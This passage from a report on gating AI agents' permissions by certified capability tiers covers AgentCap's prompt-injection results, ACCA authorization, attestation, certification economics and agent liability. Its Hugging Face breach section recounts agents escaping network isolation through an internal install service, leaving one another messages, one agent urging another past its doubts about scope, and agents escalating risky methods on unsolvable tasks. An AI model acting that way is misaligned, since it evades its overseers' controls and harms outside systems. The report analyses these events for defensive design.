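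Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write something, which a tool gateway can't prevent. In others, the gateway enforced the policy correctly, but the attack exploited a detail that the policy didn't protect or a source that nobody had labelled.

The zeros for GPT-5.4 are less conclusive than they look. Each figure comes from a single run, using existing attacks that nobody had adapted to AgentCap. Suresh and Gao rightly fixed the policies before the test and included no rules aimed at particular attacks. But they wrote the policies from the tools and the descriptions of the users' tasks, and a company rarely has a complete list of the tasks its agents will receive.

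Policies can also block actions they should allow. A program that checks AgentCap policies before use found that a sample customer-service policy made it impossible to delete a customer, because the action required a permission that another rule forbade the agent to hold at the same time. A company with hundreds of rules would need a check like this. Speed shouldn't be a problem, because each step measured took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

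Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker can't forge signatures or get around the gateway. If an agent finds another route to a resource, AgentCap's results no longer apply.

### Authority that changes with the evidence

AgentCap's tokens expire quickly, but its policy doesn't change when the reason for trusting the agent disappears. Shajari's design, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), recalculates an agent's authority whenever the supporting evidence changes.

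ACCA separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test result is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and it is applicable if current conditions match those of the test. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if both hold:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here, Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, which affects what evidence counts. For example, a test of version 17 of a harness remains a true record after the agent moves to version 18, but it may not apply to version 18. Evidence that counts supports claims about the agent, such as that it trades safely without supervision. Under the company's policy, those claims determine the agent's permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling set by the principal.

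A tier certificate would be one piece of evidence in this scheme. The company could then withdraw a permission automatically when the certificate expires or the agent changes, without relying on an administrator to remember which permissions depended on the certificate.

#### An order that becomes out of date

Each time the agent's authority changes, ACCA increases a version number. Shajari uses an order waiting in a queue to explain why. With trading limits taken from one of his tests, the example could go like this:

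1. The agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and its authority is at version 41. It requests an $8,000 order. The gate approves the order, marks it with the number 41 and puts it in a queue.
2. Before the order leaves the queue, the market becomes much more volatile than it was when assessors tested the agent. The test results are still valid, but they no longer apply.
3. ACCA recalculates the agent's authority and lowers the limit to $1,000. The version number rises to 42.
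4. Another program takes the order from the queue to send it to the broker. The gate compares 41 with 42 and rejects the order.
5. If the policy allows another attempt, the agent must request approval again under version 42, where $8,000 is over the limit.

Nobody edited the policy or the agent's permissions in this example, so a system that rechecked orders only after an administrator changed something would have sent the order.

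Shajari's test was simpler than the example and had no queue. The order was approved under version 1 and went straight to the gate after the version number had risen to 2. The gate rejected it before anything reached the simulated broker.

In a separate test, ACCA reduced the agent from live trading to proposing small simulated orders when the market left its normal range, then restored its authority under version 3 when the market returned. An order approved under version 1 would still need fresh approval, even though the agent's limits were the same as before. Requiring fresh approval seems right for a payment too, since someone may have paid the bill another way in the meantime.

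Other tests checked that ACCA responds to the right changes. Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. Given identical evidence, a cautious policy stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

#### Between the last check and the payment

Checking the version number helps only if nothing changes afterwards. To make a payment, the company creates an instruction, a program sends it to the bank, the bank accepts it and the ledger records it. If the agent loses its authority after the last check but before the bank accepts the instruction, the payment goes through anyway.

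Checking just before sending shortens the gap, but the gap closes only if the resource compares the version numbers at the moment it makes the change. The company can do this in its own database by making the comparison and the change a single operation, but an outside bank would have to build support for it. Shajari did not test a connection to an outside provider. Until banks support such a check, the company could hold large payments in its own queue, where it can still cancel them, until just before the bank's daily deadline.

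#### How far the evidence goes

ACCA comes closer than AgentCap to tying permissions to a certificate, but the evidence for it is thin. Shajari alone devised the framework, built the software and wrote the tests, all in one simulated trading system, and he has patent applications pending on related ideas. The 48 scenario tests show that the software follows his design, but they don't compare the design with other ways of updating permissions.

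The tests also supplied each change directly to the software. In practice, somebody has to notice that the market has changed or that a supplier has updated a model. If nobody does, the version number stays the same and the gate keeps approving actions. Somebody must also have recorded which permissions depend on which evidence, and Shajari has no general method for finding dependencies that people have missed.

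ACCA uses one version number for all of an agent's authority, so any change to that authority voids every approval the agent is waiting to use. If the system is sensitive to warnings, someone who could trigger false ones could stop the company's payments without stealing anything. Shajari suggests requiring confirmation before acting on ambiguous warnings and using separate version numbers for separate kinds of work, but he hasn't built the separate version numbers.

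### Hardware attestation and ledgers

AgentCap and ACCA both rely on other systems to establish which agent is running. Ruan's platform would use hardware for this, running agents inside trusted execution environments and tying their identities to the hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program's memory separate from the rest of the machine. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the code it has loaded.

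For the invoice agent, the certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the tested model, harness and standing instructions. The gateway would issue a permission token only if the attestation showed the same fingerprint. This would detect a replacement of any of these parts, which a login can't reveal. Of the methods discussed here, it most directly checks whether the running agent is the certified one.

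But an attestation covers only what the hardware measures. If the harness runs in the protected environment but calls a model on the supplier's computers, the supplier could change the model without changing the fingerprint, so the supplier would have to attest its model too. The agent's memory and the documents it reads change constantly, so a fixed fingerprint can't include them, and a forged email could mislead an agent even if its attestation is valid.

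Ruan's platform would also put agents' contracts and records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. Programs on the ledger would enforce the terms of each task, and an independent check would take place before any irreversible action. Operators would put down deposits, which they would lose if their agents broke the rules.

A ledger can block an action only if the action needs the ledger's approval. Suppose the invoice agent has a login to an ordinary bank that isn't connected to Ruan's platform. Even if the ledger listed the agent as tier 2 and barred it from releasing payments, the bank would still accept its request. The ledger might later help establish what happened, if somebody reported the payment accurately. To prevent the payment, the company would have to move the bank login from the agent to a gateway that checks the ledger. The gateway would then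 block the payment, and it could do so just as well by checking an ordinary database.

Deposits may discourage deliberate violations, but they need to be large. If an operator can gain €50,000 by breaking a rule and has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the deposit is above €500,000. A deposit can't stop an agent from misreading a credit note, but it might give the operator a reason to test the agent more carefully.

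The case for a ledger is stronger when several organisations rely on the same records and none trusts another to keep them. Suppose a buyer, a supplier and a bank all accept an auditor's certificates for agents. A buyer that kept the list could quietly raise its own agent's tier or delete a suspension after a dispute. On a shared ledger, the others would see the change, and all three could learn of a suspension at the same time. An auditor that everyone trusts could do much the same by publishing a signed list, so a ledger is most useful where no such auditor exists. Within a single company, a ledger adds complexity for little benefit.

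Ruan illustrates the platform with the design for a financial settlement between countries. He gives no results from a running system, so he has not shown that the platform works in practice.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were undergoing internal tests of their cybersecurity skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

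The published accounts mention no tier certificates, so we can't tell from the breach whether certificates would have helped. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for these tests to find out what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own judgment after the fact, and detecting the activity might not have stopped it. But the breach still tests the assumptions behind AgentCap and ACCA.

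Proving the agents' identities would have made little difference, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had swapped or impersonated them. The agents OpenAI had chosen to test did things it had not authorised.

The main failure was that the agents could act without passing through an effective gate. OpenAI had cut many of them off from the internet but let them use an internal service for installing software, which had its own internet access. The agents got around the restriction by having that service make requests for them, in effect turning it into a confused deputy. A company that checks only what its agent can reach directly could make the same mistake, so it also needs to check what each connected service can reach.

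Agents that were supposed to work separately also left messages for one another in the same service and shared what they had found. AgentCap's rule for helper agents would have stopped one agent from using another's permission tokens, but it would not have stopped them from sharing knowledge, and knowing a way around the gate can be more useful than having a token. A company therefore has to consider what its agents could do together, even if it never intended them to cooperate.

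Some agents recognised that they were probably out of scope. One paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. This is a good reason to accept approvals only through a gate that can verify who gave them.

#### Warnings that didn't reduce authority

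OpenAI was also slow to respond. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the breach, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

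In principle, ACCA would have treated the May observations as evidence against the agents' authority and restricted the agents. But someone would have had to specify in advance which permissions such observations would affect, and then enter the observations. OpenAI staff had some of the information but didn't pass it to the decision-makers. Software can't make up for that, although with a rule that suspends an agent's permissions after any confirmed escape, nobody would have needed to recognize the escape's significance.

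METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page outside analysis of how the agents collaborated. It doesn't settle how OpenAI should have handled the warnings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks before.

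#### Tasks with no acceptable way to stop

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the breach. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they put in more effort.

An invoice agent could face similar pressure if its operator counts every unpaid bill as a failure. The company should accept "I can't process this bill" as a satisfactory result and check during certification that the agent gives that answer when a task is impossible. Otherwise the gate has to withstand the agent's repeated attempts to get around it.

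Certification tests also need strong containment. The breach happened during an evaluation, and an assessor who tests agents for a high tier will want to give them difficult tasks and powerful tools. OpenAI now plans more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. An assessor with fewer resources would need similar protection before testing comparable agents.

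AISI's tests on live systems suggest that isolating an agent after repeated violations isn't enough. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. At least six of those runs must have had fewer than three such actions. If each run had started with a fresh score, AgentCap's default rule, which isolates an agent after three anomalies, would not have triggered in those six. To stop the agents in those runs, the gate would have had to block the individual actions.

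### Bad work through permitted actions

Suppose the company has set up these controls correctly, so the invoice agent has a current certificate, the attestation matches, and the gateway holds the only credentials for the bank. The agent receives a bill for €5,000 with a €600 credit for returned goods. It should pay €4,400, but it adds the credit and pays €5,600.

A permissions check would not block a payment that is within the agent's limit and goes to the right supplier. The company could add a rule that no payment may exceed the charge on the bill, which would catch this error. But if the agent ignored the credit instead of adding it, it would pay €5,000, which the rule allows. With enough extra rules, the company would in effect be writing its own bookkeeping program, and the rules would still miss errors nobody had thought of.

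Zhu and Cai distinguish three ways an agent can improve. It can choose better actions, gain access to more tools, or come with more reliable authorisation, containment and recovery. Better gates are the third kind of improvement and don't make the agent better at its job. To check the work, Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the actual result with what the principal asked for, rather than asking the same model whether it succeeded. For the credit note, a clerk or a separate program would have to work out the correct payment independently.

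In AgentCap's results, the gateway made the agent more secure but not more skilled. With no attack, GPT-4o completed about 79 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks without the gateway and 76 with it. The gateway stopped most attacks on the same model, but it couldn't help with the 18 or so ordinary tasks that the model had failed without it.

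## Who should issue certificates and who bears the loss

A gate that checks certificates relies on them being accurate. If an issuer certified the invoice agent without testing it properly, the gate will let the agent pay bills it can't handle. The company therefore needs to know who issued the certificate, who paid for it, and who covers the loss if it was wrong.

### Four possible issuers

| Issuer | What it can observe | What it gains from a lenient result | Who pays |
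|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training and every version, but little of each customer's data and settings | Sales | The developer, and customers through the price |
| Deploying organisation | The whole agent on its real work, but little of the model's training | Lower staff costs and an earlier start | The deploying organisation |
| Independent body | Whatever the other two let it see | Repeat business, if its clients choose it | Usually the client |
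| State | Whatever the law lets it demand | Little money, but perhaps favour with an industry it wants to attract | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |

The deploying organisation has good reason to certify strictly when it would bear the loss itself. For example, a company that certifies a poor invoice agent will overpay its own suppliers. It has less reason to be strict about an agent that turns down customers' refund claims, because the customers bear the cost of its mistakes.

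Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider another possible issuer, the platform on which the agent would act, such as an online marketplace. The platform knows its own security problems best, but it may deny certificates to good agents to protect its advertising or its own assistant. They expect a government certifier to avoid that bias but to update its tests too slowly. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight where a platform competes with agent providers.

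An auditor that depends on its clients for future work is only partly independent. Clients can also try several auditors until one certifies their agent. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 clean runs for one auditor, but about a 22% chance of doing so for at least one of five. A certificate should therefore list earlier attempts, including those with other auditors. A public body could also assign the auditor so the client can't choose a lenient one.

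The company could divide the work of certifying the invoice agent. The developer would supply evidence about the model, an independent body would test ordinary bookkeeping skills, and the company would test the agent on the company's own bills and software.

### The *Delegation Rights* model

Zhang and Xu model who decides whether an agent may use a person's account on someone else's platform. Suppose the company wants the invoice agent to log in to a supplier's online shop and reorder goods. An employee may already do this by hand. The shop might exclude agents to prevent fraud and overload, or because agents don't look at advertisements.

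The model has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each first makes an investment that is useful mainly for working with the others and that no contract can specify in advance. They then bargain over the surplus, and each receives its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. The model compares three rules:

- Under platform control, the platform may shut the agent out, so the user and provider can achieve nothing without its consent.
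- Under user control, the user and provider keep part of the value even if the platform won't cooperate.
- Under certified delegation, an agent gets the protection of user control only if its risk is low enough. Otherwise the platform may refuse it.

The expected cost of harm, K, falls as the provider invests more:

K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

Here i is the provider's investment, ρ₀ is the expected harm with no investment, and ρ₁ is how effectively investment reduces it. An agent qualifies if K(i) is no higher than a threshold K̄, which means that

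i ≥ (ρ₀/K̄ − 1) / ρ₁

With Zhang and Xu's illustrative values of ρ₀ = 0.15 and ρ₁ = 2, a threshold of 0.05 requires an investment of 1. Halving the threshold to 0.025 raises the required investment to 2.5. Because cost rises with the square of investment, the stricter standard costs 6.25 times as much.

Platform control discourages investment because the platform can shut the agent out after the others have spent their money. User control reduces this problem, but the provider still pays the full cost of making its agent safer and receives only a third of the benefit. Certification can correct both problems because a provider has to reduce risk to gain protected access.

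In the main simulation, total welfare is 8.78 under platform control, 8.99 under user control and 9.86 under the best certification standard, compared with an ideal of 10.90. But the published figures are inconsistent. Subtracting the model's costs from the output reported for the ideal case gives about 6.5, not 10.90. Recalculating welfare in all four cases from the reported investments gives 8.6, 8.8, 9.6 and 10.8, so the ranking doesn't change. Zhang and Xu chose the parameters for illustration, and the results don't estimate the benefits of certification in any real market.

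The best standard in the simulation also requires more investment than the provider would choose to make, even with protected access as the reward. Zhang and Xu suggest lower fees or subsidies to close the gap. If a standard is too strict, providers don't certify, and if it is too lenient, certification does little to reduce risk.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to capability tiers. First, it uses one number for investment in both skill and safety, so a more capable agent is always less risky. GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills are a clear counterexample. Second, the basic model assumes that the certifier measures risk perfectly. In an extension with measurement error, a certifier that wants high confidence must apply a stricter standard. For example, a safety margin of 0.01 below a threshold of 0.03 raises the required investment from 2 to 3.25. Better tests would therefore reduce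 the investment good providers need to get certified.

Zhang and Xu translate the threshold into six groups of requirements:

| Area | What the agent or its provider must do |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Use only the data the task needs, and delete it when the user withdraws permission |
| System load | Respect limits on requests and retries |
| Authorisation and identity | Confirm the user's explicit permission, stay within the account's rights, and disclose automation where it matters |
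| Records | Log permissions, actions, confirmations and unusual outcomes |
| Security | Detect anomalies, suspend the agent when necessary, and report incidents |
| Accountability | Accept responsibility for out-of-scope actions and misleading claims |

None of these six requirements covers how often the agent gets its work right. The invoice agent could meet all six and still add a credit it should deduct. But Zhang and Xu want certification to be specific to a task, so that permission to compare products doesn't include permission to buy them. They also want stricter standards for irreversible or costly actions. Adding a maximum error rate for each task as a seventh requirement would bring the scheme close to tying permissions to certified tiers.

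### The case for compulsory certification

The argument for compulsion starts with harm to people who didn't choose the agent. If the invoice agent overpays a supplier, the company loses its own money, and the state has little reason to intervene. But an agent that manages clients' savings can harm people who had no say in choosing it.

The next premise is that whoever chooses the agent will take too little care. This is plausible whenever someone else bears part of the loss, which is why the provider in Zhang and Xu's model underinvests in safety.

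Lawsuits must also be an inadequate remedy. Interface describes several obstacles to them. A victim may struggle to show whose mistake caused the harm, since many firms may have contributed to the agent. An agent's unpredictability also makes it hard to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the harm, and a small provider may be unable to pay.

The case for mandatory certification also depends on tests that separate safe agents from unsafe ones, and this is its weakest premise. Agents can detect when they are being tested, updates can change behaviour unintentionally, and a good average can hide a rare type of bill that the agent always gets wrong. Finally, the harm prevented must outweigh the cost of testing and the loss of useful agents that never reach the market.

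These premises are most convincing for a few permissions, such as moving other people's money, where mistakes are serious, outsiders bear the losses, and someone can write a realistic test. They don't justify requiring certification for every agent that reads invoices.

#### Cost to small developers

Certification has a large fixed cost. If it costs €100,000, a developer with 100 customers must recover €1,000 from each, while one with 100,000 customers needs only €1.

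Legislators can exempt small firms, as Illinois does in its audit law. An exemption is reasonable in a law about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, but it would work badly for permissions, because a small firm's agent can misdirect a payment as easily as a large firm's. It would be better to require certificates only for dangerous permissions and to subsidise the tests.

#### Advantage to incumbents

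In the opinion piece *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) lists regulation that unintentionally favours large firms among the forces concentrating the AI market. Zhang and Xu's model shows how certification could favour them, because only providers with low enough compliance costs apply. This selection is useful if their costs are low because their agents are safer, but harmful if it is only because they have more lawyers.

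Zhang and Xu recommend published standards, a right of appeal, and evidence for every refusal. These safeguards should help protect against arbitrary decisions, but they do less to prevent a standard that is needlessly expensive for everyone. Whoever sets the standard would need to show that each requirement reduces errors or harm.

#### Tests that lag behind models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so an annual audit could miss an entire version. Zhang and Xu propose reviewing the standard regularly and updating it immediately after a serious failure or a newly discovered weakness. If the available tests do not suit a new model, a person can approve the affected actions until better tests exist.

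#### False reassurance

A certificate can make people less careful. Suppose an uncertified agent gets 1% of payments wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so 0.4% of payments go out wrong. If the company replaces it with a certified agent that makes half as many errors, and the reviewer stops checking, the share that go out wrong rises to 0.5%.

Lovén argues that verification is the scarce good and that certification branding can't replace it. A certificate that states the failure rate and scope is more useful than a badge, but only if someone uses the information. A gate that automatically checks each task against the certified scope doesn't depend on a busy employee reading the certificate.

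### What laws and standards require

#### Illinois and California

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models (the most powerful AI models). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws that relied on documents written by developers.

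According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the annual audits begin in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed act, requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor checks whether the developer has substantially done so. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Because the audit covers compliance with the law, a developer could pass without anyone testing whether a particular agent can do a particular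 job.

California passed two related laws in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an organization has technical expertise and is independent of the firms it assesses. Developers do not have to hire one. The audits defined in the law examine a developer's internal controls for complying with state law. An earlier version, described by the California State Assembly, also included audits of an AI system or model itself.

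The second law regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits, and that the public can report misconduct. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, which protects much less against an auditor who hopes to be hired.

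#### The EU, NIST and Singapore

The EU AI Act is closer to certifying systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, although developers conduct it themselves for most of the uses listed in the Act.

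The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Paying a company's suppliers is not a listed use, so these duties probably would not apply to the invoice agent.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how existing standards could help organisations identify agents, control their access and record their actions. The paper proposes a demonstration project and imposes no duties.

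Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. It recommends testing agents before use, requiring human approval at important points, and limiting each agent's tools, access and autonomy.

| Law or standard | What it audits or assesses | Does it tie permissions to a certified level? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers' compliance | No |
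| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek recognition | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing directly, but it requires auditors to register | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | No, though oversight must suit the level of autonomy |
| NIST concept paper | Nothing | No, though it covers how to authorise agents |
| Singapore's framework | Nothing, but it advises deployers to test agents | No, though it advises limits on access |

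A company that wants to tie permissions to tiers would therefore have to set up the link itself. The Illinois audits might give the company some confidence in a model's developer, but they wouldn't show whether the invoice agent can process a foreign credit note.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

Suppose a supplier emails the invoice agent to offer faster delivery for a 5% surcharge, and the agent accepts. Nobody at the company authorised this. The supplier delivers early and adds the surcharge to its bill.

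If an employee had accepted the offer, the company might have to pay under the doctrine of apparent authority. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US common law, the doctrine applies when an outsider reasonably believes that a person has authority to act for the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If the company had told the supplier to discuss terms with this employee, privately telling the employee to refuse surcharges might not protect it.

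The doctrine doesn't apply neatly to software, because the *Restatement* treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. The outcome may be similar, since a company can be responsible for what it communicates through its tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority, so the case only indirectly supports holding the company to the surcharge.

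An internal tier is therefore a poor defence if outsiders don't know about it. The company could state in every message that the agent can't change prices or terms, which would make it less reasonable for a supplier to believe otherwise. Publishing the certificate with its full scope would help for the same reason. But advertising the agent only as "tier 3 certified" could lead suppliers to think it has more authority than it does.

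A payment gate wouldn't catch this kind of overreach, because the agent makes the promise by email. The company would need to check outgoing messages that might commit it to something.

Apparent authority matters less when nobody relied on an agreement. If an agent pays €5,600 on a bill when the company owed €4,400, the company can usually claim back the extra €1,200 as a mistaken payment. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer system, the victim's claim doesn't depend on what anyone believed about the agent's authority.

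### Dividing the loss

Interface suggests using autonomy levels to divide liability between users and developers. Users would bear most of it when an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and developers would bear more as users lose control. But the deploying company often chooses the level. If that company turns off an approval step that the developer recommended, the developer shouldn't become liable just because the agent now acts alone.

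Zhang and Xu instead assign responsibility to whoever could best have prevented or controlled the risk. An agent's provider would generally answer for out-of-scope actions, and an account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. If the company can't recover the €1,200 overpayment, a rule of this kind could work as follows:

- If the certificate covered only domestic bills and the company assigned the agent a foreign one anyway, the company should bear the loss.
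- If the certificate covered foreign credits but the issuer never tested any, the issuer should pay.
- If the developer replaced the model without telling anyone, and the new model caused the error, the developer should pay.
- If the certificate was accurate and this was one of the rare failures it allowed for, the company should bear the loss, because it accepted that failure rate.

An issuer can't reasonably cover every mistake a certified agent makes. Suppose a company's agent releases 100,000 payments a year with a certified failure rate of 0.1%, and each mistake costs €1,000. The company should expect to lose €100,000 a year even if the certificate is accurate. But if the true rate is 1% and a competent test would have revealed it, the expected loss is €1 million, and the issuer's carelessness accounts for the extra €900,000.

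Zhang and Xu would hold an independent certifier responsible for failures such as corruption, grossly negligent review and ignoring its own published procedures. That could leave the company to pay when the certifier was merely careless. Liability for ordinary negligence would give certifiers a stronger reason to test properly, but they would charge more to cover the risk, which would again be hardest on small developers.

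A certificate could also protect the developer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version of the California bill would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The final rule seems better, because a certificate may be out of date or cover a different task, but it gives developers less to gain from volunteering for an audit.

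Lovén raises the possibility of a professional credential whose holders are strictly liable for the AI output they sign, meaning they pay for errors even if they took reasonable care. For example, an accountant might sign for the invoice agent's payments. The victim of an error would then know whom to claim against, but this would be unfair to an accountant who had no time to check the payments or no power to refuse them.

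With compulsory insurance, a victim would not have to work out whether the issuer, developer or deployer was at fault. Interface points to UK rules for automated vehicles, under which the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. Insurers of AI agents could also use their claims records to check whether agents in higher tiers cause smaller losses on the same work.
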